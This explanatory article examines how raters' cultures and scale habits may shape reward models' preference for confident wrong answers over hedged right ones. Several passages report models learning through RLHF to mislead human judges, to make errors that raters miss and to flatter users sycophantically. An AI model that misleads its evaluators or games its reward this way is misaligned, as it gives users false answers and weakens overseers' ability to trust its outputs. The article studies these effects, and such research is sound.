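# How the cultural make-up of rater pools affects reward models' tolerance for confident wrong answers

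## How human ratings become a reward for sounding sure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on people's judgements of the models' answers. Developers adopted it because most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. The people who compare the answers make up the rater pool. They may live in one country or many, and some may be reading in a second or third language. Their choices reflect both what they know and what they like to hear, and many raters seem to like an answer less when it admits doubt. If that dislike is stronger in some places than in others, the make-up of the pool could affect how readily a chat model gives wrong answers confidently.

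No published study appears to have tested this directly by having raters in several countries choose between answers that vary in both correctness and hedging. The argument therefore relies on related evidence and on how reward models are trained, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the usual procedure into three stages. A developer starts with a language model trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text. In the first stage, the developer trains it further on answers that people have written, so that it follows instructions and keeps to a suitable style.

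In the second stage the developer collects comparisons. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give several different answers to the same question. A rater reads two answers and picks the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. (In a pointwise rating, the rater scores a single answer on a scale.) Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements of chatbot answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the longer answer, which was right and hedged. The worry is about comparisons in which the rater prefers a confident wrong answer.

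The developer then fits a reward model to the choices. This is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number for each answer, the reward r. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal rewards. An answer with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one with a two-point lead has an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on the gap between rewards, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change them. Fitting means adjusting r until the predicted chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so an answer earns reward because raters pick it, whatever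 their reason. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models rely on surface features such as length and compliance.

In the third stage, the chat model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts too far tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. In the idealised case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimization. This method relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the raters' tastes still influence the chat model.

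The formula has a single r for all raters, so fitting it has to combine their conflicting preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain why in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). At the best fit, an answer's average predicted chance of winning must equal its actual average in the pool. The predicted average rises whenever r rises, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. With only two answers, the rule is a majority vote, so changing the pool can change which answer gets the higher reward.

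### Ways of sounding sure or unsure

The examples below concern the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Wording that signals uncertainty; some papers say "weakener" | "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure." |
| Strengthener | Wording that signals certainty | "I'm certain it's Canberra." |
| Plain statement | An answer with neither | "It's Canberra." |
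| Abstention | Declining to answer for lack of knowledge | "I don't know." |
| Disagreement with the user | An answer that contradicts what the user has said | To a user who has said Sydney: "No, it's Canberra." |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice | To the same user: "Yes, Sydney, well remembered!" |
| Calibration | The match between expressed confidence and the actual rate of being right | A model attaches "80% sure" to a hundred answers, and eighty are right. |

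Readers take plain statements as confident even when they contain no claim to certainty, so a wrong answer as simple as "It's Sydney" can sound sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 participants hard trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants relied on replies that opened with strengtheners (expressions of certainty) nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements nearly as often. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. All the participants lived in the United States, and Zhou and colleagues warn that people from other cultural backgrounds might read the same words differently.

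Chat models may abstain because they don't know the answer, but they also decline requests for safety reasons, and studies do not always separate the two. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of raters mark ten kinds of fault in model answers and another group score the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error. That suggests raters penalize abstention heavily, but the refusal category included both "I don't know" and "I can't help you with that".

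### How often the wrong answer wins

Tolerance for confident wrong answers is the probability that a reward model, or the raters whose judgments it was trained on, will rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one.

Three quantities give a rough account of it. A rater notices the error with probability d. Correctness is worth v points to the rater, on the same scale as r, and a hedge costs h points. For a rater who notices the error, the hedged right answer is worth v − h more than the wrong one, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the wrong answer wins with probability σ(h − v). A rater who misses the error sees two answers of equal apparent merit, one of them with a hedge in it. The wrong answer then wins with probability σ(h), which is above one half whenever h is positive. Weighting the two cases gives

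P(confident wrong answer wins) = d·σ(h − v) + (1 − d)·σ(h)

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose two pools of raters both have v = 2, but one dislikes hedges (h = 0.4) and the other mostly doesn't mind them (h = 0.1).

| Share of raters who notice the error (d) | Wrong answer wins, averse pool | Wrong answer wins, easygoing pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 52% |
| 15% | 53% | 47% |
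| 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 100% | 17% | 13% |

The confident wrong answer wins a majority in the averse pool when fewer than about 23% of raters notice the error, and in the easygoing pool when fewer than about 6% do. Between those thresholds, the make-up of the pool determines which answer the reward model favours. At d = 0.15, a developer who hires the averse pool trains a reward model that favours the confident wrong answer, while hiring the easygoing pool to rate the same answers to the same questions produces one that favours the hedged right answer. A half-and-half pool is evenly split at that point, so a few more raters of either kind would tip the majority.

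Outside that band, culture changes the margin but not which answer wins. If half the raters notice the error, the right answer wins in both pools. Valuing truth more lowers the share of errors the averse raters must notice for the right answer to win, but only from 40% at v = 1 to about 16% however large v becomes. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many errors real raters catch.

### How many errors raters catch

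The fault-marking study by Hosking and colleagues can be used to estimate how often raters catch factual errors. They hired native English speakers through the recruitment site Prolific, told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and then annotated a subset of the answers themselves. The raters flagged factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. If every flag was correct, the raters caught about a fifth of the faulty answers, which is within the range where the two hypothetical pools diverge. This estimate is rough because the researchers checked fewer answers than the raters did, and it comes from summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models from 2023.

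In the same experiment, when the researchers instructed the models to answer authoritatively, raters flagged 2.2% of answers as faulty and the researchers flagged 24.6%, so raters caught about one in eleven of the faulty answers. When the researchers instructed the models to be cautious and uncertain, raters flagged 7.1% and the researchers 12.5%, so raters caught more than half. Confident wording therefore lowers d as well as avoiding the penalty h. The formula treats d and h as separate, so it probably understates the advantage of sounding sure.

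More recent work suggests that raters still often miss errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied medically relevant chatbot answers, where a false detail can sit inside mostly correct text. First-pass annotators often missed factual errors that medical experts or fact-checkers later confirmed. d can also fall as training goes on. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. RLHF did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. Raters judging a model already trained on human ratings may therefore face errors that are harder to spot.

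In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five reward models' tolerance for confident wrong answers. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last. They gave each model pairs in which the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the wrong answer was unhedged. Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led a public ranking of reward models, scored the wrong answer higher in 73.5% of pairs on school mathematics and 54% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but only 33% on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options. Across all five models and four test sets, the rate ranged from 22% to 76%.

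So the quantity is large in good reward models and varies by subject within a single model. A fixed penalty for hedging would not easily explain this variation alone. The reward model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, its counterpart of d, presumably also contributes. Fein and colleagues did not compare rater pools, so their figures don't show whether culture has an effect.

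### From a slight tilt to a habit

Two steps in training can enlarge even a small split, such as 53 to 47. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. If the panel is large enough and 53% of raters prefer the wrong answer, the reward model is then trained as though all of them did.

The other step is the final training, which puts the reward lead into an exponent. A 53% share corresponds to a lead of only 0.14 points. Suppose a chat model starts out giving the two answers equally often, and β = 10 (again an illustrative figure). In the idealised case, training on the averse pool's rewards makes it give the wrong answer about 80% of the time, while training on the easygoing pool's rewards makes it do so about 20% of the time.

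*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average weight e^(βr) than answers that do not. The paper focuses on sycophancy, but the proof applies to any behaviour that can be identified in an answer. To test the result, the researchers used public reward models to score answers that endorsed a user's false belief against answers that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then generated several answers to each question with a chat model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

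Averages can mislead here, as Shapira and colleagues also point out. Suppose the averse pool rates ten confident wrong answers to one question. Nine contain a subtle error that 15% of raters notice, and the tenth contains an error that all of them notice. Each of the nine scores 0.14 points above the hedged right answer, and the tenth scores 1.6 below it, so on average the wrong answers score slightly worse than the right one. Very gentle training therefore makes wrong answers a little rarer overall, but harder training favours the nine subtle ones and makes wrong answers more common. A reward model that gives obvious errors low scores can still teach a chat model to make errors that raters miss.

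### Two ways in for culture

Culture could enter through h. In one place a reader may take "I think" as ordinary courtesy, and in another as a sign that the speaker has not done the work. (Where raters score answers one at a time, local habits in using a scale can pass for such a difference.)

Culture could also affect whether raters catch errors (d). A rater working in a third language may miss the one false clause in a fluent paragraph, and an answer about Kenyan land law is easier to check for someone who has dealt with it. Raters' willingness to check also matters, and may depend on local norms as well as on pay and time. These effects would move the reward in the same direction as a preference for certainty, even if raters had no such preference.

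Better-informed raters would help if d is low but do much less if h is high. Comparisons alone may not reveal which is at work. The averse pool's 53% could equally come from raters with half the dislike of hedges (h = 0.2) who notice only 4% of errors. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that when raters differ, pairwise choices cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences, and rankings of three or more answers are needed. In the small model, an easier remedy is to give the same raters two correct answers, one plain and one hedged. There is no error to notice, so the plain answer's share of the choices is σ(h), and any remaining difference between pools must come from d or v.

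## Who rates model answers, and under what instructions

Few descriptions of commercial rater pools have been published, and most are several years old. A much-cited one comes from OpenAI, which hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that 19 of the contractors answered a voluntary survey, in which 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The researchers estimate that at least 96% of the prompts were in English, so many of the contractors were probably rating in a second language.

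OpenAI also screened candidate raters by comparing their rankings of model answers with its researchers' own, with a rough cut-off at 75% agreement. Someone whose background led them to favour different answers from the researchers was therefore less likely to get the job. As a result, the raters' preferences were probably less varied than their nationalities suggest.

Two years earlier, the 21 OpenAI raters who answered a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) were more likely to be White and American. A developer can therefore change the make-up of its pool substantially between projects. But the tasks changed too, so comparing the two resulting models would reveal little about the effect of the raters.

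Anthropic recruited raters mainly in the United States for an early assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company invited US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later hired others through the freelance site Upwork. At one stage roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers also tried Mechanical Turk's international workforce, and spot checks suggested that its data was considerably worse, but they didn't study this systematically. In their demographic survey, 82% of 115 general workers and 68% of 28 regular ones described themselves as White. The published table doesn't give nationality.

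Half of OpenAI's respondents came from South or Southeast Asia, while most of Anthropic's data came from Americans. But the two companies also gave their raters different instructions, so comparing them would not isolate any effect of culture.

### Instructions on truth and doubt

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model learned from the labels that put helpfulness first. This amounts to lowering v, the value of correctness, so more raters would have to notice an error for the right answer to win.

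Even the stricter evaluation instructions allowed some inaccuracy. Outside high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law, raters were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. The instructions also include an example of a misleading hedge. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear." This advice is sound when the fact is settled, and following it requires raters to reward an answer that disagrees with the user.

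Anthropic encouraged doubt much more in its guidance. It told raters to be suspicious of strong factual claims and statistics, and said the assistant should be humble, especially on important or sensitive questions. In one example, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Raters were never to reward an exact price, since the model could not know it. A good answer simply stated that the model can't search the internet. The best answer also gave a rough guess of a few hundred dollars and suggested a search engine. A rater who followed this example would rank a hedged estimate first, abstention second and a confident invention last.

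In a message to its regular workers, Anthropic suggested testing the assistant with nonsense questions, such as why one should add machine screws when cooking pasta. The company wanted the model to contradict the user. In the same message, it suggested treating factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful.

Guidance of this kind can reduce the penalty for hedging, h, without helping raters notice errors. Anthropic's written instructions told raters to check facts, but Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and saw that they often preferred answers with broken web links. Hosking and colleagues' raters also missed most errors despite similar instructions.

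If the guidance led raters to like hedges, h would be negative. At h = −0.2, a hedged right answer would beat a confident wrong one 55% of the time even if no rater noticed the error. But raters who missed errors would also prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plainly stated right one, so they would still need to check the answers. It is uncertain how closely Anthropic's raters followed the guidance. Their choices agreed with those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

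### Datasets that record where people live

Three newer public datasets link each preference to a person's country. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, which includes the question about South Africa's president. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) explains the design of Meta's Community Alignment dataset. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead used AI models to write preferences based on people's answers to an existing survey.

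| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, from 75 countries | 3,603, from five countries | 2,000 survey respondents, from 20 countries |
| Recruitment | Prolific | A data-labelling platform, at $28–90 an hour | Existing national surveys of values |
| Languages | English, apart from about 1% | English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi; 66% of comparisons not in English | English only |
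| Task | Score up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1–100 with the number hidden | Choose the best of four answers | No rating: AI models write a preferred and a rejected answer to fit each person's survey responses |
| Country balance | 300 each for the UK and US; 33 smaller country studies with regional quotas | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India; 2,215 people form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 100 per country, matched to the population by sex, age and education |
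| Main skews | White, Western and educated; over 40% from the UK and US | Only Brazil and India lie outside Europe and North America | Wording reflects the AI models' style |

None of the three was designed to study factual accuracy. PRISM participants each held six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial in their community. The South African question is therefore unusual in having an answer one can look up. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They also told the models to keep answers within 50 words, which leaves little room for caveats.

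Community Alignment includes both preset questions and questions that the annotators wrote themselves. For the opening question of each conversation, a model produced three answers meant to reflect diverse values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 questions, so raters can be compared directly. In PRISM, by contrast, participants nearly always judged answers that nobody else saw.

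PLURAL is the least useful for studying hedges. Agarwal and colleagues kept survey questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about how the world is, so there are hardly any facts to get wrong. The survey respondents never saw a chatbot's answer, so any difference in hedging between the preferred and rejected answers mostly reflects how three AI models write.

### How much countries differ

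In PRISM, participants from different regions ranked the 21 models differently. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

These shifts are hard to interpret. The 33 country studies outside the UK and US had about 900 participants in total, or some 27 each, and Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings. Participants also raised different topics, which affected how models ranked. Americans, for example, raised abortion more than people from any other region. Using the same number of conversations of each type for every participant reduced this problem but did not remove it.

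In the PRISM study, refusals lowered scores considerably, and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them somewhat less. Neither is quite the same as declining to answer for lack of knowledge. The estimates are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether the penalty is larger in some countries. Together, the features of style and refusal that the researchers tested accounted for just 6% of the variation in scores.

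Most PRISM participants said beforehand that factual answers were important to them, but these general statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer. So raters could say in a survey that they value truth highly and still reward a confident mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison alongside their dataset. YouGov, a polling company, recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the five Community Alignment countries. Participants read everyday prompts, such as a question about who the Normans were or a request for help with public speaking, and picked one of four answers. Most participants read in their national language, but half of those in India used English. Three of the answers varied along a scale of values, such as traditional to secular, and the fourth was Llama's default answer.

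People within each of the five countries disagreed widely, but the overall pattern of values was much the same across countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were so ordinary. Their finding is evidence against the simple view that each country has its own taste in answers.

Countries did differ markedly in how often participants picked the default answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, while random clicking would give 25%. The main analysis excludes these choices, so the similarity in values rests on about 39% of the American choices and 65% of the Indian ones. Indian participants may have liked the default style less, found the translations less natural or clicked less carefully. The gap can't be read as a difference in attitudes to confidence, because the answers were designed to vary in values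 and any difference in how sure they sounded was incidental. It does show that people in different countries can respond differently to the same set of answers.

Countries are easier to tell apart when the questions are about values. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89% of the time when given the original survey responses and 78% of the time when given the preferences that the AI models had written (chance is 20%). This is consistent with the YouGov result, because a classifier can combine many small differences over dozens of questions about subjects such as religion and family, even if two countries overlap heavily on each one. The everyday requests are probably a better guide to tolerance of confident wrong answers, since most factual questions don't touch on religion or family.

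Safety ratings give an estimate of how much culture matters compared with other differences between raters. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets in which people judged whether content was harmful or offensive. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict the ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. On average, though, zone explained only about 5% of the variation between raters. If attitudes to hedging follow the same pattern, differences between individuals would matter far more than the mix of countries in a pool. Changing that mix would move the average only slightly, though this could still reverse a close majority.

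### What is known about current pools

Google's *LaMDA* paper (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) includes demographic tables for its raters, with a US pool for the safety ratings. Information about later commercial pools is harder to find. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports limited visibility into who annotates most reward datasets. Research datasets are often no better documented. Saakyan and colleagues found 1,062 candidate records in a search for safety datasets, but only eight studies reported both the demographics and the geography of their raters.

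Old figures are still cited. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes OpenAI's annotators as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi, with the two groups making up 50% of all its crowd workers. This description seems to come from the InstructGPT survey, in which eight people gave those nationalities. Stated nationality also doesn't reliably indicate culture. As Saakyan and colleagues point out, a worker with two nationalities may report whichever one brings better pay.

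*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a more recent OpenAI study, does describe its raters, but they were testing a finished product. OpenAI recruited 454 workers through Prolific, who made about 13,000 judgements. They came from 48 countries where English is a primary language, which excludes most of the world's population. Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough people on Prolific to evaluate their models in Malaysia or Zimbabwe. A developer who wants a global pool may end up with one that mostly reflects who uses the recruitment sites.

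Human raters are also no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right, which catches errors that people miss and keeps a rater's preference for confidence from affecting the score. But if the software scores answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so a model does better by guessing.

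For other tasks, an AI model can do the grading. Saakyan and colleagues report that alignment research has widely adopted AI graders, on the unproven assumption that they can simulate people with diverse perspectives. In their own tests, models did not reliably reproduce the safety judgements of raters from different cultures. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about preferences in *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to compare four chat models, and had GPT-4o simulate each participant in the same experiment. The simulated raters ranked the models in roughly the same order as the people did, but predicted individual choices poorly.

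Many AI graders have learned from human judgements, so they may pass on the preferences of an earlier pool of raters. It is unclear how much of a current commercial model's reward comes from people, AI graders or automatic checks. But Meta still considered human preferences worth paying for when it collected more than 233,000 human comparisons for Community Alignment.

The people who use chatbots could form a much larger pool than any a company hires. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) argues that feedback became much more diverse once OpenAI opened its models to the public, because users in 193 countries could give it. The users who actually do so may be a less varied group. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen where the user chooses the better of two replies, and they presume that OpenAI will use the choice to train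 a future reward model. Published accounts don't make clear how much weight such choices carry or which countries they come from.

Users also differ from hired raters in ways unrelated to nationality. They have no instructions to favour truth or humility, and they often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may miss more errors than paid raters do. Feedback from users could widen the pool's range of cultures but also make the reward model more tolerant of confident wrong answers.

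## The case that raters' culture shapes the reward

Feedback from users in many countries will change a reward model only if people in different countries rate the same answers differently. Survey research gives good reason to expect that they do. In some countries people agree more readily with any statement in a questionnaire, and in others they avoid the ends of the rating scale. These habits show up in surveys on unrelated subjects, and individuals can keep them for years. Developers fit a reward model to raters' responses, so it can learn these habits as if they were judgements about the answers. On this view, a developer who hires raters in a different country should expect a different reward model.

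Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires about subjects such as work, family and politics, not from ratings of chatbot answers. It is relevant to confident wrong answers only if people's habits in using a rating scale can change which answer scores higher, or if people with those habits also tend to like agreement or certainty.

### Habits with a rating scale

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way regardless of the question's content. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, list eight. Most research covers the three below and the habit of disagreeing.

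| Style | Habit | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Agreeing with statements regardless of content | How often a person agrees with both a statement and its opposite |
| Extreme responding | Choosing the ends of the scale | Share of answers at either end, such as 1 or 5 on a five-point scale |
| Midpoint responding | Choosing the middle of the scale | Share of answers at the middle, such as 3 on a five-point scale |

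Acquiescence is the hardest to measure, because someone who agrees with twenty statements may simply believe all twenty. Researchers therefore try to include statements that point in opposite directions. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, use this index:

acquiescence = ½ × [(A₁ − D₁)/N₁ + (A₂ − D₂)/N₂]

A₁ and D₁ are the numbers of times a person agrees and disagrees with the N₁ positively worded statements. A₂, D₂ and N₂ are the same counts for the negatively worded ones. The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a survey has ten statements of each kind, and a person must agree or disagree with each. Someone who agrees with eight positive statements and two negative ones has a consistent opinion and scores zero. Someone who agrees with eight positive statements and six negative ones scores 0.4.

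Reversed statements are difficult to write, and people may misread them, so some apparent acquiescence is probably confusion. Acquiescence also varies by subject, even though it is defined as agreeing regardless of content. In the same 16 countries, Van Dijk and colleagues found average acquiescence of 0.20 on questions about social inequality and 0.07 on questions about the role of government.

### How countries differ

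In 2006 the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing published a comparison of response styles in 26 countries. Her later summary, *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022), reports that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, was lower in northern and western Europe than in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Respondents in China and Hong Kong often chose the middle of the scale and seldom the ends, while those in India and Malaysia did roughly the opposite. Japan had the least acquiescence and the most midpoint responding of all 26 countries. A developer who moved its rating work from Japan to India would therefore hire raters with very different response habits, although many surveys would count both countries as Asian.

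Researchers often try to explain these patterns with Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Individualism, the opposite of collectivism, is high where people look after themselves instead of relying on a close-knit group. Power distance reflects how unequal a society is and how far its less powerful members accept that inequality. Uncertainty avoidance is high where people dislike ambiguity and prefer strict rules.

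Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005) looked for the same links among about 18,000 employees in 19 countries, but measured acquiescence in only 10. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues describe the results in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (2016), as do Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas. The results match Harzing's on individualism but not on the other two dimensions.

| Where this is high | Harzing, 26 countries | Johnson and colleagues, 10 or 19 countries |
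|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Less acquiescence; fewer answers at the positive end | Less acquiescence |
| Power distance | More acquiescence; more answers at the positive end | Less acquiescence; more extreme responding |
| Uncertainty avoidance | More acquiescence; more answers at the positive end | Less acquiescence |

Smith and colleagues suspect that the small number of countries explains some of the unusual results in Johnson and colleagues' study. Harzing's finding that acquiescence rises with uncertainty avoidance does hold in the larger datasets, including Van Dijk and colleagues'. But Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that some of Harzing's links changed direction depending on whether she used Hofstede's culture scores or those of GLOBE, a later international project.

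Extreme responding is also hard to predict. Some studies find more of it in individualistic countries, others find less, and Van Dijk and colleagues found no link. The most consistent result is that people in collectivist countries agree more. A developer would have to measure a pool's rating habits directly, because the culture scores of the raters' countries don't reliably predict them.

### How stable and how large the differences are

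Estimates of national acquiescence are more consistent than the explanations for it. In 2004 Peter Smith estimated acquiescence from seven published surveys, each covering at least 34 countries. Estimates from different surveys correlated at .5 to .7, even though the surveys used different questions and respondents. One survey's national scores therefore account for between a quarter and a half of the variation in another's.

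This is the best evidence that countries have lasting habits, but none of the seven surveys included reversed statements. Smith instead averaged people's agreement across unrelated statements, so countries where people sincerely held more of those opinions would also have scored high. The one survey that didn't fit the pattern had asked people to describe how others in their society behave. Acquiescence may therefore be weaker, or work differently, when people aren't describing themselves, as when they rate chatbot answers.

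Individuals' response styles also last. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite research that found all the main styles stable over one year and acquiescence stable over four. A developer could not expect a regular group of raters to lose their response styles during a project.

Smith and colleagues surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries and found that about a quarter of the variation in both acquiescence and extreme responding was between groups. This means that a group's average typically lies about half as far from the overall average as an individual's score does. Cultural zones explained much less of the variation, about 5%, in the safety ratings that Saakyan and colleagues analysed.

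That probably overstates the difference between hired rater pools. The researchers recruited through their own social networks, community groups and students' relatives, and the groups could easily have differed in education or income. Less educated and poorer people tend to show more acquiescence and extreme responding. A company that recruits English-speaking graduates in several countries might find smaller differences, but they are unlikely to disappear. Harzing found significant differences between countries even among final-year business students, most of them 21 or 22 years old.

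### What scale habits do to the reward

The two invented pools from the first section, one averse to hedges and one easygoing, can show how a scale habit might affect training. Suppose that raters now score each answer separately and the reward model learns the average score. As before, a hedge costs h points, and correctness is worth v points to the share d of raters who notice the error. The confident wrong answer's average lead over the hedged right one is then

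h − d·v

With v = 2 and d = 15%, the wrong answer leads by 0.1 points in the averse pool (h = 0.4) and trails by 0.2 in the easygoing pool (h = 0.1).

If acquiescence raises every score by the same amount, it leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. It could still distort the reward if different people rated different answers. For example, if an agreeable pool scored the Hindi answers and a critical pool scored the Japanese ones, the reward model might learn to reward features more common in the Hindi answers.

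Extreme responding, or favoring the ends of the rating scale, widens the gaps between a rater's scores. In a half-and-half pool where everyone uses the scale alike, the right answer scores an average of 0.05 points higher than the wrong one. If the averse raters spread their scores three times as widely, their preference for the wrong answer grows from 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the wrong answer scores 0.05 points higher on average. Raters who use the ends of the scale have more influence on the average, even though the pool is still evenly split.

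Extreme responding stretches scores but cannot change which answer a single pool prefers, so it affects the outcome only when raters already differ in how much they dislike hedges or how many errors they catch. It also matters only when raters give scores, because a pairwise comparison counts strong and weak preferences equally.

Extreme responders may dislike hedges more than other raters do. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite studies in which extreme responders were less tolerant of ambiguity and more strongly preferred simple thinking and decisiveness. If that extends to answers beginning "I think", the raters who most dislike hedges would also have the most influence on an average score. But most of this research measured personality with rating scales, so a habit of choosing the ends of a scale could have affected the measurements of both personality and response style.

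### Rating in a second language

Many raters work in English as a non-native language, and this changes how they use a rating scale. Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, gave 3,419 students in 24 countries the same questionnaire. Half the students in each country received it in English and half in their native language, with no choice between the two. Answers differed less between countries in the English version on 64 of the 68 questions, and the reduction was statistically significant on 58.

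One explanation is that people adjust their answers to the culture they associate with a language, which should mainly affect questions about values. Another is that people who are unsure of the language choose safe, middling answers, which should affect every kind of question. Harzing found a slightly stronger effect on questions about cultural values and ideal jobs than on questions about why students had chosen their courses, but the effect appeared in all three types of question. Both explanations may therefore be partly right.

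There is further evidence that language affects how people use rating scales. In *Rating versus ranking*, Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009) report that people with better English chose the ends of the scale more often and the middle less. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas likewise conclude that people answering in a second language show less acquiescence, choose the extremes less often and choose the midpoint more often.

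English-only rating complicates the case for a cultural effect because it may hide differences that would appear if people worked in their own languages. PRISM participants from 75 countries scored answers almost entirely in English, so their scores may understate how much countries differ. The size of this understatement is uncertain, because Harzing found that questionnaire language mattered less on a seven-point scale than on a five-point one, and PRISM's slider was much finer than either.

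In a mixed pool, cautious scoring would also reduce the influence of second-language raters. If native speakers spread their scores twice as widely, each would affect the average gap between two answers as much as two second-language raters with equally strong opinions. A developer could hire half its raters abroad and still train a reward model that mostly reflects native speakers' preferences.

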